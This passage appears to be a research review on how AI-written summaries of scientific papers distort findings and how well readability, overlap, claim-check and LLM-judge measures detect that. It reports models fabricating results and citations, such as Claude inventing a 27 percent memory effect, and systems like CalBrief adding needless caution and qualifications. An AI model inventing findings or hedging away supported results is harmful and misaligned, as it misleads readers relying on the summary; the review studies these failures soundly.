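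The 43 readers who answered a survey gave the newsletter an average of 4.7 out of 5, and all but one agreed that the summaries were comprehensive. They were about 7 percent of the 648 subscribers, and the first 40 to respond were offered a gift card. Satisfied readers may have been more likely to answer, and few of them probably compared a summary with its abstract. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the survey results. It says that "all respondents" agreed that the newsletter made it easier to keep up with new trials, but one of the 43 was neutral.

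### An invented finding

*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a much larger error. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarize a paper published with a colleague in 2018. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. The study was qualitative, and the researchers never measured memory. They ran poetry workshops with two community groups, in Manchester and Bristol, and analyzed the poems to learn how people thought about environmental change. The 27 percent figure does not appear in the paper. Claude also got the year wrong.

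It is unclear from the post whether Claude had the text of the paper. If it had only the title, it was guessing at the contents, and attaching the PDF might have prevented the error. The failure is more worrying if Claude had the full text, because it then invented a result despite having access to the real ones.

This single case shows that in April 2026 a leading chatbot could still invent a convincing quantitative result for a study that had none. Illingworth points out that a figure like 27 percent makes a sentence seem checked, and that nobody could have spotted the problem from the summary alone. A case like this can also suggest what a larger study should count, such as numbers in summaries of qualitative research.

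This case doesn't show how often errors occur, because nobody knows how many summaries it came from. The same post could have appeared whether one summary in ten had an error or one in ten thousand. People rarely post about correct summaries, which can make errors seem more common than they are. But many errors also go unreported, because Illingworth noticed this one as an author of the paper, and most readers of summaries don't have that advantage. Illingworth's impression that invented references have become rare, and that overstated findings are now the usual problem, is useful as a description of one person's experience.

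### How news of the overgeneralization study changed

Anyone can check coverage of the study by Peters and Chin-Yee line by line, because the paper, the press releases and the news stories are all public. Peters and Chin-Yee counted broader conclusions without judging whether they were justified, but Utrecht University's press release opens with the statement that chatbots produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73 percent of cases.

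The 73 percent figure is the highest in the paper, and it comes from one model, LLaMA 3.3, with one prompt, on 100 medical abstracts. "Up to" makes the sentence defensible, but readers will still remember 73 percent as a fact about chatbots. The change from "broader" to "inaccurate" is more serious, and the press office didn't make it alone. The paper's abstract warns of generalizations "broader than warranted by the original study", but its conclusion refers to "greater inaccuracies in generalization" in newer models, so the stronger wording began close to the researchers, as it did in the British press releases.

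The comparison with human writers changed more. Peters and Chin-Yee report an odds ratio of 4.85, based on only 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and their abstract words it as "nearly five times more likely". The Utrecht release repeats that phrase but doesn't name the models compared or mention that the human writers were experts writing for other experts. A release on the news site Scimex, *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, puts the result in the same sentence as the study's total of 4,900 summaries, though it limits the claim to "some chatbots".

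Live Science then reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings "in an analysis of 4,900 summaries". The comparison with experts excluded Llama and 4,300 of the 4,900 summaries. The article restored the word "experts", which Utrecht had dropped. It also quoted the researchers as saying that older models tended to avoid difficult questions, while newer ones tended to give flawed answers with authority. In the paper, that sentence describes someone else's findings, but a reader of the article would take it for a result of this study.

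The 4,900 may have come from the Scimex release, whose wording is very similar, but the texts alone can't establish what the journalist read. Some accounts kept the study's limits. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* included the researchers' point that not all generalizations are bad. Illingworth reported in a single sentence that the study compared summaries from three of the models with expert summaries of the same 100 medical articles, although that sentence, too, presents the odds ratio as "nearly five times more likely".

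## Whether automatic measures detect distortion

Checking summaries against their source papers line by line takes too long to do by hand for every summary on a preprint server or every draft in a benchmark, so most evaluations use software to score summaries. A score is useful only if it gets worse when the summary distorts its source. Researchers test this by deliberately damaging good summaries to see whether the score falls, or by comparing scores with people's judgments.

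### Readability formulas

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, surveyed 18 papers on plain language summarization and found that the Flesch-Kincaid grade was the most common measure of readability. It depends only on the average length of a text's sentences and words. The table shows the grade for four ways of reporting the invented Sift result.

| Text | Words | Syllables | Grade |
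|---|---|---|---|
| "In tests on English text, Sift did slightly better than a tuned older method, although the gap could be due to chance." | 22 | 28 | 8.0 |
| "In tests on English text, Sift did slightly better than a tuned older method." | 14 | 19 | 5.9 |
| "Sift is better." | 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| "In tests on English text, Sift did slightly better than a tuned older method. The gap could be due to chance." | 21 | 26 | 3.1 |

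Deleting the caveat lowers the reading grade by two years, even though its words are shorter on average than those in the rest of the sentence. Deleting the language, the baseline and the size of the gain too lowers it to first grade. Putting the caveat in its own sentence lowers the grade more than deleting it does, so a writer can keep the caveat and still get a good score. But a program that chose by grade alone would still pick "Sift is better."

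The formula doesn't predict people's impressions well either. August and colleagues had collected ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries, and Cachola and colleagues compared these with eight formulas. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.37 for the best formula, Dale-Chall, which counts uncommon words. Five language models reached 0.45 to 0.56. Their lead is less certain than it looks, because with 60 summaries the true figure for Dale-Chall could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.57, and because the models' figures come from the best of three prompts, chosen on the same summaries.

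One of the 60 summaries describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. People rated it 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most readability formulas put it at college level or above. The formulas count the long words in the disease's name but don't account for the explanation that follows, "a very serious lung disease".

A measure that matched people's ratings perfectly could still give distorted summaries high scores. In experiments by August and colleagues, newcomers apparently found the easy versions easy largely because those versions left out information.

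### Word overlap

Other scores count the words that a summary shares with a *reference*, usually a human-written summary of the same paper. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* explains the common ones. ROUGE-1 measures how many of the reference's words appear in the new summary, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of words. BLEU instead measures how much of the new summary appears in the reference. METEOR also counts synonyms and other forms of a word as matches.

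Suppose the reference is "Sift may improve question answering in English", which has seven words. Two summaries score very differently on ROUGE-1:

- "Sift will improve question answering in English" shares six of the seven words and scores 86 percent;
- "The new method might help software answer questions about English documents" shares only "English" and scores 14 percent.

The sentence that lost the hedge gets the higher score. Counting "answer" as a match for "answering" and "questions" as a match for "question" would raise the faithful sentence to 43 percent, still half the distorted sentence's score. This problem is worst for summaries written for different audiences, because they are supposed to use different words. If the only reference is an abstract for specialists, a good version for patients will score low.

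### Summaries damaged on purpose

Guo, August and colleagues (2024), in *APPLS*, tested 14 measures on 11 kinds of deliberate change. They started with 6,311 biomedical abstracts that had human-written plain language summaries. From each abstract they took the sentences closest to the plain summary, and translated them into German and back to vary the wording. They then changed these texts by increasing amounts. They removed sentences, added unrelated ones or shuffled the order. They also altered numbers, names or verbs, or turned statements into their opposites. Finally, they added definitions or replaced sentences with simpler ones, which should do no harm in a plain summary.

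ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR fell when the text became simpler, and so did BERTScore, which compares words by meaning instead of spelling. These scores also fell when the researchers made simple text harder, so they were reacting to any change of wording. Adding definitions lowered several scores too. None of the eight established scores detected the altered numbers. GPT-4's marks out of 100 responded to missing content, false statements and simpler wording, but less to shuffled sentences.

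The number test doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. The software added between 1 and 5 to each number, which turned 59 million infections into as many as 64 million. The same step would turn Sift's lead of 0.8 points into as much as 5.8, and missing that change would be far worse. The starting texts also had flaws. After they were translated into German and back, 17 percent of the annotators' ratings for faithfulness were below neutral.

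None of the 11 changes specifically targets a hedge, a caveat or a baseline. Deleting sentences will sometimes remove a caveat, but the score may then fall only because the text is shorter. Guo and colleagues built the test so that others could add changes to it, and one that turns "may reduce" into "reduces" would be easy to write.

### Claims and checklists

A program can split a summary into separate claims, look for evidence for each one, and score the summary by the share of claims that the evidence supports. With a checklist, someone lists the important facts in the source, and the score is the share of them that the summary covers, as in AutoPR's test of social media posts.

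Suppose the checklist for the Sift paper has five items: the three English datasets, Sift's score, the tuned baseline's score, the single training run, and the possibility that the result is due to chance.

| Summary | Claims supported | Checklist items covered |
|---|---|---|
| "On three English datasets, Sift scored 71.2 against 70.4 for a tuned baseline." | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| The same, plus "It also runs twice as fast." | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
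| "On three English datasets, Sift scored 71.2 against 62.0 for an older method." | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

The claim check catches the invented speed, which the checklist misses because speed isn't on it. Only the checklist catches the two missing caveats and the swapped baseline. A claim check can't find omissions because it covers only the claims in the summary. An evaluation therefore needs both, and the quality of the checklist depends on the person or model that wrote it.

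Claim checking also has to allow for added explanation, which a faithful abstract may not support. *ReLay* handled this with separate scores for faithfulness and factuality. You and Guo (2025), in *PlainQAFact*, built a similar division into a single measure, which works as follows:

1. A small model sorts each sentence of the summary into restatement or added explanation.
2. A language model picks out key phrases, and another model writes questions to which those phrases are the answers.
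3. A further model answers the questions. For restatements it may use only the abstract, and for explanations it may also use medical textbooks and a clinical reference library.
4. Software compares these answers with the phrases in the summary. The closer the match, the higher the score.

The sorting matters because 44 percent of the 2,740 sentences in their collection of human-written plain summaries were added explanation. But it is hard to do consistently, and annotators with biomedical degrees agreed on sentence type with a kappa of only 0.43. A restatement mistaken for added explanation may pass because some textbook supports it.

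To test PlainQAFact, You and Guo had GPT-4o rewrite every sentence of 200 human-written summaries to make it false. They report each measure's AUC, the chance that it scores a true summary higher than a false one, which would be 50 percent for guessing. PlainQAFact and an older question-based measure that used only the abstract both reached 96 percent. On added explanations alone, PlainQAFact reached 83 percent and the older measure 79, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. GPT-4o reached 99 percent on the full summaries and 89 on the explanations when simply asked to judge them.

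On text by language models, GPT-4o's AUC fell from 99 to 76, and PlainQAFact's fell to 66. You and Guo partly attribute the drop to the labels in that collection, which count any sentence traceable to the source as correct even if it contains a mistake. The collection also had only 33 false summaries, so GPT-4o's true AUC on it could be anywhere from 60 to 90. The earlier 99 may be too high because GPT-4o had written the false sentences it was judging.

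A larger problem is that the false summaries in both collections consisted entirely of sentences that GPT-4o had falsified or that annotators had marked as false. A summary that distorts a paper is usually wrong in only one sentence, so nobody can infer from these figures how often the measure would detect the omission of a single "may".

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, compared two general claim checkers with human annotators on 958 claims. The claims came from paragraphs that models had written from memory, so the study tested factuality, not summaries. VeriScore, which looks for evidence on the web, had a kappa of 0.27 with the human verdicts. The other checker, which used the text of one survey paper per topic, reached 0.05, barely above chance. VeriScore agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed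 with each other (kappa 0.30), but this comparison favours VeriScore because the annotators' main evidence was the web results it had found. The annotators agreed much better in the life sciences (0.57) than in the arts and humanities (0.06), where they often disagreed about what counts as a supported fact.

### Measures of certainty

When a summary drops a hedge, the topic, the numbers and most of the words stay the same, so detecting the change requires a separate measure. In 2021, Pei and Jurgens released a program that rates how certain a sentence sounds, from 1 to 6. Abu Ahmad and colleagues averaged its ratings over each paragraph in their study of overclaiming, which compared models that had extra training on scientific papers with the general models they came from.

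The science models sounded more certain, with a median of 4.87 compared with 4.84 for the general ones. With tens of thousands of paragraphs, a gap of 0.03 can be statistically significant, but no reader would notice it. In two of the seven pairs, the science model had the lower average. Abu Ahmad and colleagues say that no dedicated measure of overclaiming exists and that nobody has fully established whether this program can serve as one.

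An average is also a poor way to find distortion in a summary. If one sentence in ten rises from 3 to 5, the average goes up by only 0.2. Adding a few plain definitions can raise the average as much without strengthening any claim. A confident sentence may also be what the paper supports. A useful measure would match each finding in the summary with the same finding in the source and subtract one rating from the other.

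Another approach is to give an LLM judge a list of questions, such as whether the summary drops a hedge or presents a hypothesis as a fact. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a model write such lists from a description of the task. The judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The system averages the scores within each topic, and a small network trained on human-labelled English examples uses the averages to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

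With Qwen3-235B as the judge, using the lists worked better than only asking for a verdict. Average balanced accuracy rose from 76.7 to 81.6 percent on answers based on retrieved documents, and from 70.1 to 74.9 percent on news summaries. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 50 percent. These figures measure only the final verdict, not how well a question about hedges finds lost hedges, and neither collection consists of research summaries.

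### Rewriting for another audience

Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, tested whether automatic measures can detect which audience a summary is for. They took 50 documents from each of four collections of science papers and changed the summaries in five ways: adding unrelated sentences, building the summary up one sentence at a time, lengthening it or shortening it without changing the content, and rewriting it for an undergraduate, a journalist or a specialist. They used two models as judges, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Prometheus 7B.

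Both judges tended to rate summaries as more informative when they contained more sentences from unrelated papers. Most measures also changed by over 5 percent when a summary became longer, even though its content stayed the same.

The audience test is less clear. Cachola and colleagues expected scores to fall after a rewrite, because the new version no longer suited the original readers. Few measures fell, and several of Prometheus's scores rose. But a faithfulness score should stay the same if the rewrite is accurate, so a fall would be a flaw in the measure. The test is also weak evidence about any one measure, because the correlation appears, from the printed results, to use only four average scores, one for the original and one for each new audience. A measure passed if the correlation was −0.4 or lower, and four scores in random order would meet that threshold 37.5 percent of the time.

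In a second test, 20 people, including researchers, nurses and students, asked questions from their own work. Two models summarized ten abstracts for each question, with and without a description of the reader, and the readers compared the summaries in pairs. None of the automatic measures agreed with their choices much better than chance. Agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two measures designed to account for the reader's role and needs scored below zero.

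The overlap scores were unlikely to do well because the researchers used the titles of the ten papers as the reference. The Llama judge had also written half of the summaries, while readers strongly preferred those by the other model, DeepSeek-V3.1. If Llama rates its own style more highly, that could explain some of its scores below zero. Readers chose the summary that met their needs, but such a summary can still misstate a paper. Cachola and colleagues therefore show that these measures don't predict usefulness, but not whether they detect distortion.

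### How far to trust LLM judges

The agreement between LLM judges and people depends heavily on the task.

| Task | Judge | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate reading ease (*Evaluating the Evaluators*) | Llama 3.3 70B | Correlation 0.56 | 0 |
| Spot summaries with every sentence falsified (You and Guo) | GPT-4o | AUC 99 | 50 |
| Spot false summaries by language models (You and Guo) | GPT-4o | AUC 76 | 50 |
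| Judge answers based on documents (Sheth and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B with questions | Balanced accuracy 82% | 50% |
| Judge news summaries (Sheth and colleagues) | Qwen3-235B with questions | Balanced accuracy 75% | 50% |
| Predict a reader's choice (*Information Satisfaction*) | Llama 3.3 70B | Agreement −0.18 to 0.05 | 0 |

The 75 percent figure for news summaries is an average across languages, which range from 65 percent for Amharic to 86 percent for Spanish. In Burmese, a simple request for a verdict worked better than the list of questions. A developer who wants to use a judge to check hedges in English biology summaries needs agreement figures for that task.

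Even a fairly accurate judge can leave an editor with a lot of work. Suppose 40 of 400 summaries are unfaithful, and the judge correctly classifies 75 percent of both the faithful and unfaithful ones. It will flag 30 of the unfaithful summaries and miss 10. It will also flag 90 of the 360 faithful ones, so three out of four flags will be false alarms. That may be acceptable for choosing which drafts to read first, but not for publishing every draft the judge passes.

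Most of these judges are at least a generation behind the best models of late 2026, which may well do better. The newer models still need the same test, because a judge that reliably spots invented facts may not detect a missing comparison group.

### Scope, caveats and baselines

*FactPICO*, one of the oldest studies here, comes closest to a test of individual failures. Two fifth-year medical students rated 345 GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca summaries of trial abstracts. They separately marked the population (part of a finding's scope) and the comparator (its baseline). The marks ran from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate), so they covered omissions as well as errors.

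One trial compared general advice on healthy eating with several levels of personalized advice, one of which involved a genetic test. GPT-4's summary left out the people who got general advice and compared those who had a risk gene with those who didn't. That comparison sounds reasonable, and a lay reader would have no reason to suspect that the trial was designed to test something else.

The best automatic measure used a language model to identify the trial's key elements, then used those elements to judge the summary. Its correlation with the experts (Kendall's tau) was 0.39 for the comparator and 0.27 for the population. If there were no ties, the measure and the experts would have put about 69 percent of pairs of summaries in the same order for the comparator and about 64 percent for the population, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Editors need to find the bad summaries, but the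 measures were better at ranking the three models.

Researchers have compared measures for baselines and scope with expert judgments, but only for medical trials and with old models, and the results were weak. The population mark also doesn't cover other parts of scope, such as how long a trial lasted or which datasets a computer scientist used. None of these studies has a validated measure for caveats. The closest substitute is a checklist for which someone lists each caveat by hand, and its verdicts would still need checking against people's. The 2021 program and the question lists are promising for lost hedges, but their developers and users have not yet shown that either can reliably find those missing from a research summary.

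## Tests of ways to prevent distortion

No automatic measure has yet proved able to find the caveats a summary has lost, so it would be better to prevent the loss. The attempts already discussed (a lower temperature, instructions to be accurate, Williams's background abstracts and AutoPage's checkers) had mixed, tiny or unproven effects on accuracy. Researchers have also tried changing what the model reads, how a system grades evidence, who edits the draft, and whether each statement has a link to its source.

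### Abstracts and full papers

A model summarizing an abstract can't include a caveat that the abstract leaves out. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, studied *spin*, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. One of their examples is a trial of two breast cancer treatments that found no significant difference in how long patients went before the disease got worse. The abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other. An earlier research team had rewritten this abstract without the spin and added that 35.4 percent of the patients on treatment A had died by the time of the analysis, compared with 33.5 percent of the others. A model given only the original abstract could still correct its tone, because the non-significant result is there, but it couldn't report the death rates. At best, it could tell the reader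 that the abstract doesn't give them.

Such gaps aren't rare. In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) cite studies of medical abstracts that left out harms, gave numbers that didn't match the article, or drew conclusions stronger than the evidence. They also used four automatic measures to score how well full articles supported 10,000 abstracts. Support varied between abstracts, but the measures agreed so poorly (correlations from −0.04 to 0.52) that we can't tell from the scores how many abstracts are unreliable. Models trained on the better-scoring abstracts did better than models trained on the same number of random ones. This is promising, but the gains were on the same kind of automatic measures used to pick the abstracts.

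Abstracts may also sound more certain than the rest of the paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result. It gave the abstract, discussion and conclusion each a rating from 1 to 10. In six of the journals, the discussion had the weakest claims on average. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally strong. A model given only the abstract may therefore miss the more careful version of a result. But Thelwall didn't test whether summaries of abstracts are more confident than summaries of full papers. GPT-OSS 120B also gave all three ratings at once with the whole article in view, so its ratings may partly reflect how abstracts usually sound.

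An October 2026 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Abstracts or full text?*, Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026) had two small models write lay summaries of biomedical articles from either the abstract or the full text. The summaries written from abstracts averaged higher across 11 automatic measures in every comparison, and prompting with abstracts was about five times faster.

That average is a weak measure of faithfulness. Four of the 11 measures are readability formulas, four compare the summary with a human one, and only three check its claims against the source. The researchers also rescaled every measure so that the best system in a comparison got 1 and the worst got 0, however close they were. In one comparison, the systems given 1 and 0 on a readability formula were less than one school year apart. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5-0.8B working from full articles had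 the best score of four systems on two of the three factuality measures but came third overall. Across eight comparisons, Qwen scored better with full text than with the abstract every time on one factuality measure and seven times on another, but always scored better with the abstract on the third.

Both models have only about a billion parameters and may simply fail on long texts. An average *eLife* article has about 14,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), compared with 217 for its abstract. After extra training on full PLOS articles, the second model produced summaries that overlapped so little with the human ones (a ROUGE score of 0.09, compared with 0.41 after training on abstracts) that they were probably useless. An earlier study with a larger model found that full text did better on several measures. Evgin and colleagues did not ask experts or lay readers to rate the summaries,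 and none of their 11 measures is designed specifically to detect missing caveats.

Giving a model the full text doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a test of automated peer review, *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that models with only the abstract gave confidence scores between 0.5 and 1. With the full paper, nearly all scores were above 0.7, but many errors remained. Singha Roy and colleagues reduced overstatement by combining full documents with an instruction about claim strength, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Within any one system, the number of documents a report cited had almost no relation to how far it overstated them (a correlation of 0.03).

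No one has yet measured how many caveats current models keep when they get the full paper instead of the abstract. The argument for providing the full text is simply that the limitations section can't affect the summary unless the model receives it.

### Instructions about the strength of evidence

An instruction can help when the source contains the information the model needs. Yun and colleagues had 22 models read 30 cancer abstracts, each in versions with and without spin, and rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised the models' ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for human experts in the earlier study. Prompting the models to decide whether an abstract contained spin before rating the treatment reduced the effect to 1.14 points. The same prompt helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other fields.

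These figures are for ratings, but the models also wrote plain language summaries, and the spin carried over into them. Three models that judged these summaries rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the underlying abstract had spin. Yun and colleagues didn't test the two-step prompt on summaries, although that would be an easy experiment. The models they tested are also at least two generations old.

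Asking a system to grade evidence can make it too cautious. Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026), in *CalBrief*, put together 16 packages of related AI papers, on subjects such as web agents and safety, and 96 takeaways, which are conclusions about what a package as a whole shows. People checked every takeaway and gave it one of two labels:

- **moderate:** a benchmark result or several consistent sources directly support it;
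- **weak:** the support is only partial, indirect or narrow.

A limited scope alone is not a reason to mark a takeaway down. A conclusion about one benchmark can be rated "moderate" if its wording stays within that benchmark and the evidence supports it there, even if nobody has tested the method in real use.

The researchers tested a system, also called CalBrief, on these packages. A language model picks out the supporting papers and the gaps in the evidence, and fixed rules turn these into a label. The rules can also assign "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence". For example, the label may become "uncertain" if the package has no outside validation for a takeaway.

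People had labelled 61 of the 96 takeaways moderate. CalBrief labelled 2 of those 61 moderate, 22 weak, 16 uncertain and 21 insufficiently supported. Across all 96, it matched the human label 3 times. Labelling every takeaway moderate would have matched 61 times, and three models that gave labels without using the rules matched 61 to 66 times.

Part of this failure comes from the scoring. People used only two labels, so "uncertain" always counted as wrong. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash, Fu and colleagues attribute about 63 percent of the shortfall to the extra labels, 36 percent to the rest of the system, including its rules, and 1 percent to the added information about gaps. But CalBrief really is cautious. Even if both extra labels count as "weak", it gets only 37 of the 96 right. A version with a rule against marking takeaways down for limited scope did no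 better and had one exact match.

CalBrief's rules are much stricter than a line in a prompt such as "state the limits of the evidence", so the result doesn't show that such a line would do harm. Still, the three models in the follow-up also became more cautious once they could answer "uncertain", even without CalBrief's rules. That fits Liao and colleagues' finding that some current models add useless qualifications when asked for accuracy.

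To see what this costs a reader, suppose that two later papers repeat the Sift tests with ten training runs per system. Both find that tuning the older method adds about 8 points on the three English datasets. A system could report this in two ways:

- **Supported:** "On three English datasets, tuning the older method adds about 8 points."
- **Understated:** "It is uncertain whether tuning improves the older method, because nobody has tested it in real use."

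A company that runs the older method on its default settings would learn from the first sentence that tuning is worth trying and requires no new software. The second sentence gives it no reason to try, and makes the 8-point gain sound as doubtful as Sift's original 0.8-point lead, so the reader can't tell the strong finding from the weak one. The first sentence already includes the limit it needs ("on three English datasets"). Doubt about whether the gain holds elsewhere belongs in a separate sentence.

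### Editing by experts

*A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (Im and Färber, 2026) shows what experts change in a model's draft. GPT-4o-mini simplified expert-written summaries of papers on language technology. Readers from science and engineering fields outside computer science marked difficult passages and compared the simplified summaries with the originals. They found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons. Computer scientists who could see the readers' marks then finished revising 47 of the drafts.

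The paper prints one text in all three versions, about a dictionary for language software:

| Original | GPT-4o-mini | Expert's revision |
|---|---|---|
| "computational lexicon" | "computer-based dictionary" | "computational lexicon" |
| "syntactic information" | "grammar information" | "syntactic information" |
| "not suitable to use in generation directly" | "not easy to use" for creating sentences directly | "not directly suitable for generating new sentences" |

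Two of these edits restore technical terms. This may also make the text harder to read, since specialist terms were among the things readers most often marked as difficult. The third edit matters more for accuracy, because the model had described an unsuitable tool as an inconvenient one and the expert restored the limitation. Other drafts by GPT-4o-mini have similar slips. An "arbitrary threshold" became a "chosen limit", which omits that the researchers could just as well have chosen another. An F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, became "accuracy", a different measure. The paper doesn't print the experts' versions of those two texts.

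The unedited drafts did better on automatic scores. Their average BLEU score against the original text was 0.95, compared with 0.35 for the experts' revisions, because the experts had reworded more. The drafts also had a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade, 12.1 compared with 13.0. In the dictionary text, the expert changed "about" back to "approximately", which means the same but has three more syllables. The drafts' BLEU score is strange, though. A score of 0.95 would mean that most of them were near copies, but the model reworded two of the three printed examples almost throughout.

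Nobody has measured how expert editing affects what readers understand. Im and Färber didn't show the revised texts to the readers, and nobody in the Cochrane trial by Devane and colleagues read uncorrected drafts for comparison.

### Links that a program can check

Checking the numbers in a text against their sources is part of an editor's work that needs no expertise. An ordinary program can do it if every number is linked to its source. *Scientist Crew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 AI agents that uses such links to write whole papers from a research team's code and results.

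For each number, one agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw results. The number in the text is labeled with the name of its recipe, and the system runs the recipe again whenever an agent edits the paper. When an agent takes notes on an earlier paper, it must quote from the abstract, and a program checks that the exact words appear there. If either check fails, the agent that made the error must fix it before the work continues.

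A summary of the Sift paper could use the same method. The number 0.8 would carry a label such as "lead over tuned baseline", with the calculation 71.2 − 70.4. If a rewrite turned 0.8 into 8, the program would reject the sentence. The label has to identify the comparison as well as the value, because a program that only searched for 62.0 would find it in the paper and accept the summary with the swapped baseline. Nguyen and Bagci cite an audit of AI-written papers in which most of the unsupported numbers were errors of this kind, real values taken from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

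The table applies their division of labour to a summary.

| Part of the summary | A program can settle | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Whether it matches the linked value | Whether it is the comparison readers need |
| Quotation | Whether the exact words are in the source | Whether it means the same out of context |
| Significance | Whether the p-value is below 0.05 | Whether the difference is big enough to matter |
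| Scope | Whether a sentence uses a term from a list of things the study didn't test | Whether the list is complete |

Two people checked five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single AI agent without these checks. They found no errors in ScientistCrew's 260 numbers and one in the single agent's 358, a difference too small to show that the links helped.

Most of the remaining errors were overstated claims. The two people found five, three of them in ScientistCrew's papers. One paper stated that wrong labels in the training data lower the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a whole family of methods, when the study had tested only one, logistic regression. An agent meant to catch such claims had approved a similar sentence because it linked to a supported claim about logistic regression, so a link can make an overstated claim look better supported than it is.

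Nguyen and Bagci then had the system list what the study had not tested. With this list, the checking agent caught four of the five sentences, up from three, and flagged slightly fewer acceptable ones (21 of 173, down from 24). A program that used the list without any model caught two. The researchers wrote the new rules after seeing the five errors, so the gain on other papers could well be smaller. The idea seems well suited to summaries because many papers already have a limitations section, but nobody appears to have tried it for that purpose. For Sift, the list might include "other languages" and "customer help desks". ScientistCrew is also expensive to run, since it generated about 90 times as much text as the single agent.

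The effect on citations is clearer. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) tested two commercial models under pressure to cite widely. The models invented up to 25 percent of their citations without special rules, but none when rules tied every statement to approved evidence. Under those rules, they also left visible placeholders where evidence was missing. A summary of an incomplete abstract likewise needs to mark what is missing, for example by noting that the source doesn't report harms.

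### Who answers for the final text

Kong and colleagues would have a paper's authors make the judgments that a program can't. AI tools would only draft a version for each audience, offer variations in style and help to check claims. The main reason Kong and colleagues give is that AI can produce a convincing text much faster than anyone can show that it is correct. Authors also know things that no other checker does, which is how Illingworth spotted the invented memory boost.

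The objection is that authors have reasons to exaggerate. Journals and employers reward positive results. Yun and colleagues cite research that found spin in about 60 percent of abstracts in a sample of trials whose main result was not significant, and authors usually write those abstracts themselves. Scientists had also usually approved the press releases in which Sumner and colleagues found exaggeration. An author who makes the final changes to a draft might even remove a caveat that the model had kept.

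Despite this objection, a person should still be responsible for the summary, because readers need someone named who can correct a mistake, and a model can't fill that role. But the objection does mean that an author's approval shouldn't be the only check. Jha and colleagues partly address this by giving every paper a named owner who must approve it at eight stages, with written conditions under which the text can't pass. A summary could fail if it omits the scope, certainty, main caveats or baseline. Someone with no stake in the paper could then compare the summary with the paper's limitations section. That person should have the power to hold the text back, because the press offices in the British trial could refuse suggested changes and often did.

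No study has measured whether AI summaries are more or less accurate when authors approve them. bioRxiv lets authors edit the AI summaries of their preprints, so researchers could compare the summaries before and after editing. They would have to count the exaggerations that authors add as well as the errors they remove.
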